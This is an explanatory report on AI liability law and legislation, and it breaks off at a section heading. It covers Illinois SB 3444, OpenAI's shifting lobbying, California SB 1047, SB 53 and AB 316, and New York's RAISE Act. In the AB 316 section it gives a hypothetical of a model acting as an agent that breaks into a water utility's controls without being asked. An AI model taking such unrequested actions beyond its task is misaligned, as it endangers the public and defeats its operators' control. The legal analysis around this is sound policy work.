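# OpenAI's testimony for Illinois SB 3444 and its shift in legislative strategy

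## Background: who can be sued when an AI model causes a disaster

In April 2026, OpenAI testified in the Illinois Senate for SB 3444, a bill that would have barred most lawsuits against AI developers over mass casualties or billion-dollar damage. In May, according to *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026), the company told the Senate that it did not support the bill's protection from lawsuits, and it endorsed a stricter bill, SB 315. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 into law on 6 July (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*).

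How much SB 3444 would have taken away from victims depends on what they could do without it. Here, a developer is a company that trains a frontier model (one of the most capable and expensive AI models), not a person or firm that uses the model or builds products on it. In spring 2026, no American statute specified when a developer must pay for a catastrophe. Tort law governed that question. It is the branch of civil law that lets an injured person seek compensation from whoever caused the harm. Most tort law is common law, which judges have built up case by case.

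### What a victim has to prove

Suppose a frontier model helps a man with no scientific training make a toxic gas that he could not have made alone. He releases it in a railway station, killing or hospitalizing 150 people. He goes to prison and has no money, so an injured commuter sues the company that trained the model.

Her most likely ground is negligence, the failure to take reasonable care. She has to show that the developer owed her a duty of care, that it breached that duty, and that the breach caused her real damage. States word the rule differently. A bill analysis by the California Legislature (2025) summarises the state's civil code as making every person responsible for injuries caused by their lack of ordinary care or skill.

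The two sides would mostly dispute what a careful developer does. They would argue over whether the company tested if the model would help a novice make a chemical weapon, whether it trained the model to refuse, and whether it checked that the refusals held up against a persistent user. If competitors ran such tests and the company didn't, that would help the victim's case a lot. If the company did everything a sensible developer would have done and the attacker still got past the safeguards, the victim would lose, even though her injuries are the same.

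Proving carelessness is hard because the company holds the evidence and nobody can fully explain why a model answered as it did. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan proposes that courts let a victim reach a jury without further evidence of carelessness if the model did something close to an intentional wrong or a crime, or plainly violated legitimate expectations of safe performance. This is only a proposal, so a victim could not count on it.

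Recklessness is harder to prove than carelessness. A plaintiff has to show that the company consciously disregarded a serious risk, so she needs evidence such as an internal memo showing that a manager released the model after staff warned it could coach a gas attack. A company that never looked for the danger was careless but may well not have been reckless. SB 3444 would have required plaintiffs to prove recklessness or intent in suits over the largest disasters. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*, that this set the bar for companies very low, since liability for highly dangerous activities typically does not depend on the defendant's state of mind.

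Lior was describing strict liability, under which the commuter would not have to prove any fault. Weil, a law professor at Touro University, gives the examples in *Your AI Breaks It?* of rubble from a dynamite blast and a neighbour's pet tiger that bites off your hand. The blaster and the tiger's owner pay even if they took every reasonable precaution. The law reserves strict liability for "abnormally dangerous" activities, which are uncommon and can create large risks to others even when done carefully. Weil thinks frontier AI development is one of these activities, but treating any kind of software that way would be a big step for courts.

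Ramakrishnan, who teaches law at Yale, prefers negligence, partly because it better accounts for the benefits a risky activity brings to outsiders. The argument is roughly that a model that helped one attacker also helps many chemists and nurses, while its developer receives only part of the value of that help. If the developer is liable for every misuse, it may withhold products that would make people better off. There is much less disagreement about what the law currently is. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, an essay in favour of strict liability, takes it as given that victims must currently prove negligence, and treats this as one of the law's two main defects, along with its tight limits on punitive damages.

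The commuter might also try product liability, which can make the seller of a defective product pay without proof of carelessness. That depends on whether an AI model counts as a product, which Illinois legislators evidently thought needed settling. HB 5044, a House bill, would have declared chatbots to be products and made their providers strictly liable for harm. The privacy group EPIC (2026) testified for it in May. A witness for a software trade association objected to a Senate bill with a similar idea, arguing that liability for the ideas an AI system produces would violate the First Amendment (Cutinello, 2026, *Illinois Senate subcommittee holds hearing on legislation to regulate AI*).

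### When somebody else commits the crime

Under all of these standards, the commuter still has to prove causation. That is probably where the developer would have its strongest defense, because it was the man who released the gas.

The plaintiff first needs to show that the model made a difference. If the attacker could have found the same instructions in a library and followed them unaided, the company will argue that the attack would have happened anyway. The plaintiff must also show proximate cause, meaning that the harm was closely enough connected to the company's conduct for the law to hold the company responsible. The company will argue that a deliberate murder by a stranger breaks the chain of causation.

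Courts often hold a defendant liable even when a third party directly caused the harm. A landlord who ignores broken locks in a building with a history of break-ins can owe damages to a tenant attacked by a burglar, because the locks were meant to keep burglars out. A 2024 RAND primer by Ketan Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey applies the same reasoning to AI. According to the primer, most courts will hold a defendant liable for negligently enabling harm by a third party if that harm was foreseeable, though states may differ (summary reproduced in barnoldlaw's *AI Liability*, 2024). Lior's *Holding AI Accountable* (2024) likewise finds that the ordinary doctrines of foreseeability and proximate cause still apply to AI.

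Liability therefore depends heavily on what the developer could have foreseen, and developers have published a good deal on that subject. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, told Illinois senators in April 2026 that at least three leading companies had disclosed that their models might give meaningful help to novices trying to build biological weapons, according to Cutinello. After such a disclosure, a company will struggle to argue that an attack of this kind was unforeseeable.

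If a company's own safety research can be used against it in court, it has a reason to do less of that research and publish less of what it finds. Ramakrishnan regards this as a serious flaw in relying on lawsuits alone, given how much the public depends on developers to discover these risks. One could defend a bill that trades protection from lawsuits for published safety reports as an answer to this problem. Ramakrishnan's own proposal is to regulate developers before harm occurs, by empowering government bodies or neutral outside experts to check their work.

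### Why no statute had settled the question

Dean Ball writes in Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* that tort law applies to new technologies unless a law explicitly says otherwise, and notes that no law shields software. Section 230, the federal statute that protects websites, covers content that third-party users post and does not mention software in general.

In 2025, Congress came close to limiting AI regulation rather than adding liability rules. The House passed a moratorium on state AI regulation that would have replaced state rules with almost nothing, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, according to LawAI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws*. President Trump issued an executive order against state AI regulation that December, but an executive order is not a statute. By mid-April 2026, the Justice Department had not sued any state over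 its AI laws, according to *Amid artificial intelligence explosion, lawmakers debate best path to regulate* (Schweikert, 2026).

California and New York had both passed laws on catastrophic risk, SB 53 and the RAISE Act. These require the largest developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they test for and reduce severe risks. Neither law specifies when a victim can collect damages. California's legislature had earlier passed SB 1047, which did address liability for catastrophes, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

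The courts had not settled much either. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, professors and lawyers whose summaries of the common law carry great weight with courts, began a project on AI and physical harm in 2024. According to The ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, the project's lead author, Mark Geistfeld, said then that there was too little case law to summarise. He expected difficulties with the opacity of AI decisions and with dividing responsibility among the companies in a supply chain. Suits have since been filed, including *Raine v. OpenAI* in California and *Garcia v. Character Technologies* in Florida, but the early ones mostly concern chatbots and suicide. Ramakrishnan told the Illinois Senate in April that many of the suits rest on the common law, Schweikert reported. That is decent evidence that tort law can apply to developers, but weaker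 evidence of how a court would treat a developer whose model a murderer had used against 150 victims.

### California's AB 316

A legislature can also change a single rule of tort law. California did so with AB 316, which bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The Assembly gave the bill final approval by 78 votes to 0 in September 2025, and it became law on 13 October, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025). It has been in force since 1 January 2026.

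The Children's Advocacy Institute, a co-sponsor, compared the rule to the one for dog bites, where a negligent owner can't shift the blame onto the animal. An AI system has no bank account or insurance, so a victim who could blame only the system would collect nothing. The institute's letter to the governor, *Request for Signature* (2025), presents the bill as a clarification of what even its opponents agreed the law should be, and the bill's text supports that description. Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46* shows that defendants keep their other defences, including evidence on causation and foreseeability. According to AGORA, a database of AI laws, they may also still point to the fault of other people.

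AB 316 would do very little for the commuter, even in California, because the company would blame the man, which the law allows. The statute matters more if a model working as an agent on a routine task breaks into a water utility's controls without being asked to. The developer could not then use its most tempting defense, that the model acted on its own, but the victims would still have to prove negligence.

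### Shield, deemed compliance and preemption

Public debate over SB 3444 often conflated three legal devices that would affect the commuter very differently, partly because people use "safe harbor" for more than one of them.

A liability shield bars courts from holding a company liable if the company has met set conditions. If a developer met the conditions of a shield like SB 3444's, a commuter who sued could prove that the developer had been careless and still get nothing.

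Deemed compliance means that obeying one set of rules counts as obeying another. For example, a developer that follows European Union rules might not have to file a second set of safety documents in Illinois. This saves the company work but doesn't affect the commuter's lawsuit, unless a statute protects developers from liability if they comply.

Federal law can preempt, or displace, state law, and the effect on a plaintiff depends on the wording Congress chooses. Proposals often exempt "generally applicable" laws, roughly those that do not single out AI. LawAI thinks a court would probably not consider SB 53 generally applicable, but warns that experts disagree about what the term covers. Ordinary negligence law seems likely to survive under such an exemption, while AB 316 seems unlikely to because it applies only to AI.

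SB 3444, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), contained a liability shield and two deemed-compliance clauses, one of which let a developer satisfy the shield's conditions through European rules or a federal agreement. Another clause provided for the whole act to end once there were overlapping federal rules. This resembles preemption, except that the state gives way voluntarily. A company could favor some of these provisions and not others, which is roughly how OpenAI explained its support for the bill in May.

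### How a bill moves through the Illinois Senate

When a senator files a bill as its sponsor, it goes automatically to the Committee on Assignments, which decides which committee, if any, will consider it. The Senate President appoints four of the panel's six members. The idea for a bill need not come from its sponsor. Senator Bill Cunningham, a Chicago Democrat, filed SB 3444 on 4 February 2026, and Cutinello described it as an initiative of OpenAI. The bill went to the Executive Committee and then to a subcommittee on AI and social media, which Cunningham chairs.

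SB 3444 had a subject-matter hearing on 9 April. At such hearings, members discuss a topic but need not vote, as IPHA's *Illinois General Assembly 101* explains. The official notice, the Illinois General Assembly's *Senate AI and Social Media Hearing Details* (2026), lists SB 3444 among 47 bills under "Subject Matter", with none up for a vote.

Anyone can put a view on record by filing a witness slip. The slip lets witnesses register as a proponent, an opponent or as having no position on the merits (ACLU of Illinois, 2026), but it has no option for supporting only part of a bill. Witnesses can explain their positions in spoken or written testimony, but the Senate does not make recordings of its committee hearings public, so written statements and press reports matter more than they would in the House.

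To advance, a bill needs a majority of the committee to report it to the full Senate by a deadline that the Senate President sets. It then needs 30 votes in the Senate, 60 in the House and the governor's signature. Under the Illinois General Assembly's Senate rules, a bill that misses the committee deadline automatically goes back to the Committee on Assignments. The President extended the deadline covering SB 3444 three times, but the bill went back on 22 May without a vote in any committee, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). This does not formally kill the bill, because the Committee on Assignments can send it out again during the same General Assembly.

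## California SB 1047 in 2024: OpenAI opposes a liability bill

Less than two years before its testimony in Illinois, OpenAI opposed a California bill that would have let the state sue frontier developers over catastrophes. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced the bill, SB 1047, in February 2024. *Wired* magazine later described OpenAI as playing defense on liability bills. SB 1047 fits that description only partly, because OpenAI opposed the bill but never mentioned liability in the letter explaining why.

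### What developers would have had to do

The final version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million. It also covered versions of those models fine-tuned (trained further on additional data) at a computing cost above $10 million.

Before training a covered model, a developer had to secure it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol, the bill's name for a safety framework. The developer had to publish a redacted version of the protocol and show the Attorney General the full version on request. Before releasing the model, the developer had to test whether it could cause or materially enable a "critical harm" and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could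 not release the model. Outside auditors would check compliance every year from 2026, and the developer had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the Attorney General.

SB 1047 defined critical harm to include mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The definition also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a serious enough crime if a person did it. A catch-all clause added other harms of similar gravity. The bill did not specify how many casualties count as "mass", and its dollar threshold was half the one in SB 3444. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, which is roughly the library defense that the developer in the railway station case would try.

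### Who could sue, and for what

SB 1047 let the Attorney General, but not victims, sue over violations of these duties. If a violation killed or injured someone, damaged property or created an imminent threat to public safety, the Attorney General could seek a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30 percent for later violations. For a model that cost $200 million in computing, the maximum would be $20 million for a first violation and $60 million for a later one. The Attorney General could also seek damages, punitive damages and court orders. Developers could not use their contracts to shift this liability to customers.

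Suppose the station attack had happened in California with SB 1047 in force, and the developer had skipped its tests. The state could have sued the developer, and the injured commuter could have brought her own negligence case, because the bill preserved existing rights and remedies. Her case might have been stronger than it would have been without the bill, because she could have cited a published protocol and an audit report.

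Neither case would have been automatic, because the developer's duty was reasonable care, not strict liability. A court would consider how good the protocol was, whether the developer had followed it, how it compared with competitors' protocols, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. The bill called these factors relevant but not conclusive, so a developer with an excellent protocol could still lose, whereas a liability shield would have protected it.

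### How the bill softened

Earlier versions of the bill were tougher. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's June analysis, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), describes a version with the same $500 million threshold but a higher standard. The protocol had to give "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce a model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A new state office, the Frontier Model Division, would have accredited auditors and reviewed developers' certifications. The Attorney General could have asked a court to order a model deleted after harm or an imminent threat. The committee nonetheless considered the requirements "not onerous" because they resembled procedures developers already claimed to follow.

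The most important change to liability concerned when the state could seek large penalties. In July, Anthropic (2024), a rival developer, complained to the Assembly Appropriations Committee that the state could sue for them even if nobody had been harmed. The final text limited those penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat, although the Attorney General could still seek a court order earlier. Legislators also replaced the "reasonable assurance" standard with "reasonable care" and dropped the Frontier Model Division, moving some of its powers to an existing agency. Not every change favored developers, as legislators also moved the first outside audits up from 2028 to 2026.

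Most of this had happened before OpenAI wrote its letter, which is dated 21 August. The Assembly printed a heavily amended text on 19 August and made its last floor amendments on 22 August, according to FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024).

### OpenAI's arguments and Wiener's replies

OpenAI (2024) told Wiener in a letter that it supported the aim of developing frontier models safely but opposed the bill. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, signed the letter, and the company also sent it to journalists.

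Kwon mainly argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models, because a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation. He compared AI to the telephone and the internet, which the federal government mostly regulates. He said states could handle narrower matters such as bias in hiring, deepfakes and data center construction.

Congress had passed no comparable law for California to defer to, which weakened this argument. Kwon pointed to an executive order, companies' voluntary commitments to the White House, and three bills in Congress that OpenAI supported. OpenAI described one bill as backing the new US AI Safety Institute, another as widening access to AI research resources, and the third as being about education. As described, none would have required a company to test a model before releasing it.

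Wiener agreed that Congress would ideally deal with the problem but doubted that it would, according to PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill*. He told the Los Angeles Times that he would welcome a strong federal law that preempted his bill, though he expected an "uphill fight" to pass one (*AI safety bill passes California Legislature*, 2024). By spring 2026, his doubts had proved mostly correct.

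On national security, Kwon argued that chemical, biological and nuclear risks belong with federal agencies, which have the technical expertise and intelligence information. He reasonably worried that states competing for the same few experts would spread them too thinly. But SB 1047 told developers to consider guidance from the federal AI Safety Institute, so California would not have been working entirely alone. Wiener replied that making companies test their products thoroughly would strengthen national security. That is plausible, but it doesn't settle whether the state or federal government should check the tests.

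Kwon argued that clear federal rules would help the United States keep its advantage over China, while SB 1047 would threaten California's growth and slow innovation. He did not estimate what the bill would cost OpenAI or anyone else. Wiener replied that the bill only required large labs to test their models for catastrophic risk, which they had already committed to doing. If so, the extra work should have been modest, though a company may still reasonably object more to a legal duty with penalties than to a promise it can revise.

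The last argument was that people and companies would leave. Kwon warned that engineers and entrepreneurs would go elsewhere, and he quoted Representative Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, on the risk that companies would incorporate elsewhere or not release models in the state. Wiener called this a "tired argument", Fortune (2024) reported, because the bill applied to any company offering its services to Californians, wherever it was based. Moving its headquarters would therefore not help a company avoid the bill, but this reply did not address the concern about withheld models. Lofgren gave the example of Meta, which had recently decided not to release some advanced models in Europe because of European rules. OpenAI did not say that it would withhold models from California.

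Wiener also complained that OpenAI had not criticized "a single provision of the bill", which was nearly true. Kwon did object to having the Attorney General and a new Board of Frontier Models enforce it, but only on the ground that these were state bodies.

### Whether OpenAI objected to liability

Kwon's letter does not mention lawsuits, damages or the standard of care. The closest it comes is its objection to state enforcement. Under the bill, the Attorney General was the one who could sue for damages, so opposing enforcement by that office meant opposing the liability clauses too. But the same objection would apply to a state office that only collected safety documents.

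OpenAI arguably also objected to the bill's liability provisions indirectly, because Kwon wrote that the company shared the concerns in Lofgren's letter (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). Lofgren criticized the bill for holding a model's original developer liable when someone else misused it, mainly because she thought developers would stop releasing open-source models. But Kwon quoted her only on innovation and on companies leaving. ThePrint reported that OpenAI had also said the bill created an uncertain legal environment, which might mean lawsuits but could just as easily mean conflicting state rules.

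Other opponents attacked the bill's liability provisions much more openly. Two days after OpenAI's letter, the California Chamber of Commerce and other business organizations sent legislators a *Floor Alert* (2024) with a heading that criticized the bill's "untenable liability risks." *Floor Alert* compared a model to an engine whose designer must pay for any dangerous vehicle later built around it, even if the engine had no defect. The comparison overstated developers' liability under the final text, which required reasonable care and excluded harms that a developer had not caused or materially enabled by creating or releasing the model. The Chamber had a better point when it asked whether releasing a model could ever count as reasonable if the developer could not rule out a catastrophe caused by a third party, a question the bill left to the courts.

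The liability objection was widely circulated, but OpenAI left it out of its letter. The omission is only weak evidence that the company was content with the liability clauses, because a company asking legislators to reject a bill gains little by complaining that it might have to pay for a disaster, and national security is a better public argument. The letter supports the claim that OpenAI opposed a bill containing liability clauses, but doesn't establish that it opposed the bill because of them, though that may be true. OpenAI openly rejected state regulation of frontier safety, which it would later testify for in Illinois.

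### Anthropic wanted more weight on liability

Anthropic's two letters show that a developer could dislike much of SB 1047 but approve of its liability provisions. In July it declined to support the bill as written. It wanted the state to hold companies responsible for catastrophes instead of prescribing how to prevent them, a subject with no established best practices. Under its proposal, each developer would design and publish its own protocol. If the protocol fell short of best practice in a way that materially contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability, even if someone else had also helped cause it.

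Anthropic defended this by comparing AI models to laptops. A court would rightly not blame a laptop manufacturer for a terrorist attack planned on one of its machines, because the manufacturer can't realistically prevent it. But developers can train an AI model to refuse to help, so Anthropic thought they had a duty to investigate catastrophic misuse and take reasonable measures against it. The commuter's lawyer would make a similar argument about foreseeability. The position also suited Anthropic, because a careful company would pay little in most years under liability after a catastrophe, but would pay every year to comply with a regulator's detailed rules.

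Legislators adopted many but not all of Anthropic's amendments. On 21 August, the date of OpenAI's letter, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs". It added that it was not certain of this, and it did not ask Newsom to sign. It praised the bill for clarifying that developers may share responsibility for foreseeable misuse and for tying their liability to the quality of their protocols. It also said compliance was feasible for companies like itself. But it still worried that the rules for auditors were ambiguous and that the Attorney General could seek court orders before any harm occurred, and it disliked the short deadline for reporting incidents and the broad protections for whistleblowers.

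OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed about whether California should wait for Congress. Anthropic accepted that the federal government might, in theory, be best placed to handle these risks. But it expected serious misuse to become possible in perhaps one to three years, and feared that Congress would not act in time.

### Newsom's veto

The Assembly passed SB 1047 by 48 votes to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate approved the amended version by 30 to 9 the next day. Eight members of Congress had already urged Newsom to veto the bill, according to Fortune. He vetoed it on 29 September.

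Newsom (2024) objected mainly to regulating models based on their size and cost. He argued that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous, so a law aimed at the largest ones could give the public a false sense of security. He also faulted the bill for applying strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, regardless of whether the system was used in a high-risk setting or handled sensitive data. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

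OpenAI got the result it wanted, but Newsom rejected its central argument. He said California did have a role in regulating AI's national security implications, and that a California-only approach might well be warranted, especially if Congress did not act. The Chamber of Commerce had made his complaint about size and cost, but OpenAI had not. He shared OpenAI's general concern for innovation and, like OpenAI, made no specific objection to the liability clauses.

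Senator Scott Wiener called the veto a setback for the oversight of massive corporations in his office's statement, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*. In 2025 he introduced SB 53, which drew on recommendations from experts Newsom had convened.

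## OpenAI's requests of 2025: federal preemption and deemed compliance

When OpenAI opposed SB 1047, it argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models but said little about how. It made a more detailed proposal in March 2025, when the Trump administration asked for suggestions for its AI Action Plan, a statement of federal AI policy. OpenAI proposed that companies cooperate with the federal government voluntarily and get relief from state laws in return. In August, it asked California to treat developers as complying with state law if they had committed to a European code or federal testing.

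### The March 2025 submission

Chris Lehane (2025), then OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, called the arrangement a "voluntary partnership". A company that joined would keep the government informed about its models' capabilities and risks. In return, it would get classified intelligence about threats, an easier path to government contracts, protection for the information it shared, and relief from state AI bills, of which Lehane counted 781 so far that year. The Department of Commerce would oversee the partnership, perhaps by remaking the US AI Safety Institute, the federal body that worked with companies on testing models.

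A company could also stay out of the framework. Meyer (2025) pointed out in *OpenAI points to China as reason why it should escape copyright rules* that the framework would not have set rules, and that mass firings had already gutted the Safety Institute. The bargain would have replaced duties that a state could enforce with cooperation that a company could end at any time.

Lehane was inconsistent about how many state laws should be preempted. The proposal begins with relief from all 781 bills, at a time when states were considering measures on everything from deepfakes to bias, according to Insurance Journal (2025). Kwon had told Wiener seven months earlier that states could handle those subjects. A later sentence in the submission mentions only state regulations on "frontier model security", with SB 1047 as the example. The number 781 was also a poor measure of the burden, because most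 bills never become law. State legislators introduced well over 1,000 AI bills in 2025 and enacted more than 100 laws, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026).

OpenAI also asked for protection from liability in the narrower sentence. Lehane wanted participating companies to receive "liability protections including preemption" of such state regulations, which would free them from the uncertainty that some state liability regimes created. In an interview published in Insurance Journal, he suggested the same for companies that let the Safety Institute review their models. OpenAI had therefore sought this kind of protection thirteen months before the Illinois testimony.

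The request was brief, though, and its scope was unclear. The word "including" suggests that Lehane wanted something beyond preemption, but the submission doesn't specify what. The commuter injured in the station attack could still sue the developer for negligence if the protection covered only special statutes like SB 1047, but probably not if it covered every state liability regime.

Lehane argued mainly that burdensome state laws would give Chinese developers an advantage, because states can enforce their laws more easily against American companies than Chinese ones. Oliver Roberts, an adjunct law professor, made a more practical case in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Preemption Request Highlights State Laws’ Downsides* (2025), arguing that developers might have to follow 50 different safety standards and report to 50 sets of agencies. He admitted that a preemption law would be hard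 to write. Congress would have to define AI, then decide whether to displace every state AI law or only those on frontier models, which would still let states regulate uses of AI such as job interviews.

### The failed moratorium

Lehane acknowledged in a footnote that preempting state laws would require an act of Congress. Congress considered one within months. The moratorium the House passed was cruder than OpenAI's plan because it would have given companies relief from state laws without requiring them to cooperate with anyone. Meta, Google and Microsoft lobbied for it, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Transformer's *Tech's scared of the RAISE Act*. That summary did not mention OpenAI.

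The Senate's 99-to-1 vote against the moratorium made preemption unlikely for the rest of the year. Andrews reported in *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk* that New York's legislature had already passed its own frontier safety bill on 12 June, while Congress was still debating whether to block such laws. So a developer that wanted lighter rules now had to ask the states for them.

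### The August letter to Governor Newsom

On 11 August, Lehane asked Newsom for deemed compliance in the letter *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (2025). The letter was clearly aimed at SB 53, Wiener's new bill, though it never named it. The state Senate had already passed SB 53 37 to 0, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

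Under Lehane's proposal, California would treat some frontier developers as compliant with state requirements, such as any requirement to publish a safety framework or report dangerous incidents. A developer would qualify by signing the European Union's Code of Practice, a voluntary code that helps AI companies show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It could also qualify by entering a "safety-oriented agreement" with a federal agency such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, which evaluates model capabilities that might threaten national security. Illinois's SB 3444 would later offer similar routes to its liability shield.

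OpenAI was close to qualifying on both counts. It had announced the week before that it intended to sign the European code, and it had committed to working with CAISI on evaluations.

Under the proposal, a developer's status in California depended on whether it had signed the promises, not on whether it kept them. Lehane wrote of ensuring that companies "adhere" to global and federal safety systems, but that was elsewhere in the letter and not part of the recommendation.

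### Duplicate rules or a way out

There is a decent case for avoiding duplication. Rewriting a safety framework made for European regulators with slightly different definitions for California, and again for New York, doesn't improve safety, and the staff who rewrite it could be testing models instead. In a post about the letter, OpenAI (2025) repeated its warning about a patchwork of rules and added that such rules might not make anyone safer.

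Lehane also argued that national bodies can run some tests that a state can't, because those tests require sensitive information and national security expertise. *The Safe Harbor Trap* (nomadsvagabonds, 2025), a hostile critique, agreed that California should not run its own evaluations involving classified biological threats. But SB 53 mainly required companies to publish documents and report incidents, and a state agency doesn't need classified information to receive an incident report.

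The letter's other arguments were weaker. Lehane repeated the point about China and asked California to protect small developers from compliance costs and from a "liability regime" that might drive them out of the state. That was the letter's only mention of liability. SB 53 already applied to large companies, and nomadsvagabonds noted that legislators raised its threshold from $100 million to $500 million at the end of August, so startups had little to fear from the amended bill.

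Critics objected mainly that OpenAI's two substitutes did much less than the law they would replace. According to nomadsvagabonds, the European code makes publication largely optional and focuses on informing regulators and customers, whereas SB 53 required companies to publish their safety frameworks. CAISI's agreements are voluntary, its findings need not be public, and California can't enforce them. nomadsvagabonds distinguished harmonization, in which governments align their definitions and paperwork but each still enforces its own law, from substitution, in which obeying one set of rules means another no longer applies. OpenAI asked for substitution, though it called this harmonization.

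Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, a small nonprofit that worked on SB 53, argued that the proposal could have exempted OpenAI and other major developers from key safety and transparency duties (Goldman, 2025, *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law*). The letter's wording supports his argument. If a developer promised in its published framework to test whether each model helps with chemical weapons, then skipped the test, the Attorney General could seek a penalty under SB 53. Under Lehane's proposal, the developer could answer that its agreement with CAISI already made it compliant, even if CAISI had never looked at chemical weapons.

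The injured commuter could still sue, but she might have less evidence to show a jury. Transformer's *SB 53 might actually pass* pointed out that published safety policies could help courts decide what counts as reasonable care. If a developer could meet California's requirements without publishing its policies, she would have to obtain them through litigation.

OpenAI could have asked for less and still solved most of the duplication problem. It could have asked California to accept a European or federal document in place of the state's own, as long as the document covered the same topics, the developer followed it, and the state could act if the developer didn't.

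### What SB 53 required

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that it covers "catastrophic risks", which include incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. Companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a safety framework, and they must not make misleading statements about their compliance. Developers must also share assessments of catastrophic risk with the state and publish a report when they release a new frontier model.

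Companies generally have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). The law also protects whistleblowers and lets the Attorney General seek civil penalties (Governor of California, 2025). MultiState put the maximum at $1 million per violation, which is small compared with the revenue of any company the framework rule covers.

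The law includes neither SB 1047's liability clauses nor third-party audits. The audits would have started in 2030, but legislators removed them at the end of August. Lehane's letter had not mentioned audits, so it is poor evidence that OpenAI was responsible for their removal. Transformer noted that without an outside check, catching a company that broke its own framework would depend almost entirely on whistleblowers.

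OpenAI got a small part of what it had asked for. In his *SB 53 Signing Message*, Newsom wrote that the law authorized a "compliance pathway" for incident reporting, and he urged legislators to align the law with federal standards if Washington adopted any, while keeping California's high bar. Developers still had to meet the law's requirements for a framework and published reports, whatever agreements they had signed elsewhere.

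This mattered within weeks. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had broken its own safety commitments when it launched a new coding model, Fortune reported. Under SB 53, that amounted to an allegation that OpenAI had broken California law. If Newsom had accepted the August proposal, OpenAI could have pointed to its agreements instead.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53, but OpenAI never did. Government Technology counted OpenAI and Meta among the bill's largest and most vocal opponents. After Newsom signed it, OpenAI said it was pleased that California had created a "critical path toward harmonization with the federal government", according to Fortune (2025). Lehane later wrote that the company had "worked to improve" the bill, which Calvin found hard to reconcile with what had happened in the previous few months.

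Calvin also had a personal grievance: in August 2025, OpenAI had subpoenaed him for, among other things, private communications about SB 53. He accused the company of using its lawsuit with Elon Musk as a pretext to intimidate critics. Kwon replied that Encode had supported Musk in the case and had not fully disclosed its funding, and that subpoenas are a standard way to gather information. Encode denied that Musk funded it. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote in a personal capacity that "this doesn't seem great", Goldman reported. Less than a year after SB 53 passed, OpenAI asked California to strengthen it.

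### How New York's RAISE Act lost its audits

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act started out much closer to SB 1047. Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced it in March 2025, and Alex Bores sponsored it in the Assembly. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". It defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, the same thresholds SB 3444 later used.

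Under the audit clause, a large developer would have to hire an outside party every year to check whether it was complying with the act's safety requirements. The auditor would see unredacted documents, assess the company's internal controls, identify any violations and sign the report. The developer would publish the report with limited redactions, and the Attorney General could ask for the full version.

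Legislators deleted the audit requirement before the bill reached the governor. It does not appear in the June reprint of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), which both chambers passed. MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* (2025) reports that the requirement had raised concerns about cost and effectiveness, but does not name the companies or groups that objected. Within days of the deletion, the expert group that Newsom had convened in California published its final report, which recommended third-party audits.

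Legislators also removed the bill's whistleblower protections, and Bores explained that New York's labor law already covered most of that conduct. They kept the ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models, but the governor's changes in December removed it.

| | RAISE as introduced | RAISE as passed | RAISE, final | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual outside audit | Yes | No | No | No |
| Ban on releasing models with unreasonable risk | Yes | Yes | No | No |
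| Whistleblower protections | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Usual deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Maximum penalty, first violation | 5% of training compute cost | $10 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Maximum penalty, later violations | 15% of training compute cost | $30 million | $3 million | $1 million |

### December 2025: an executive order and a rewrite

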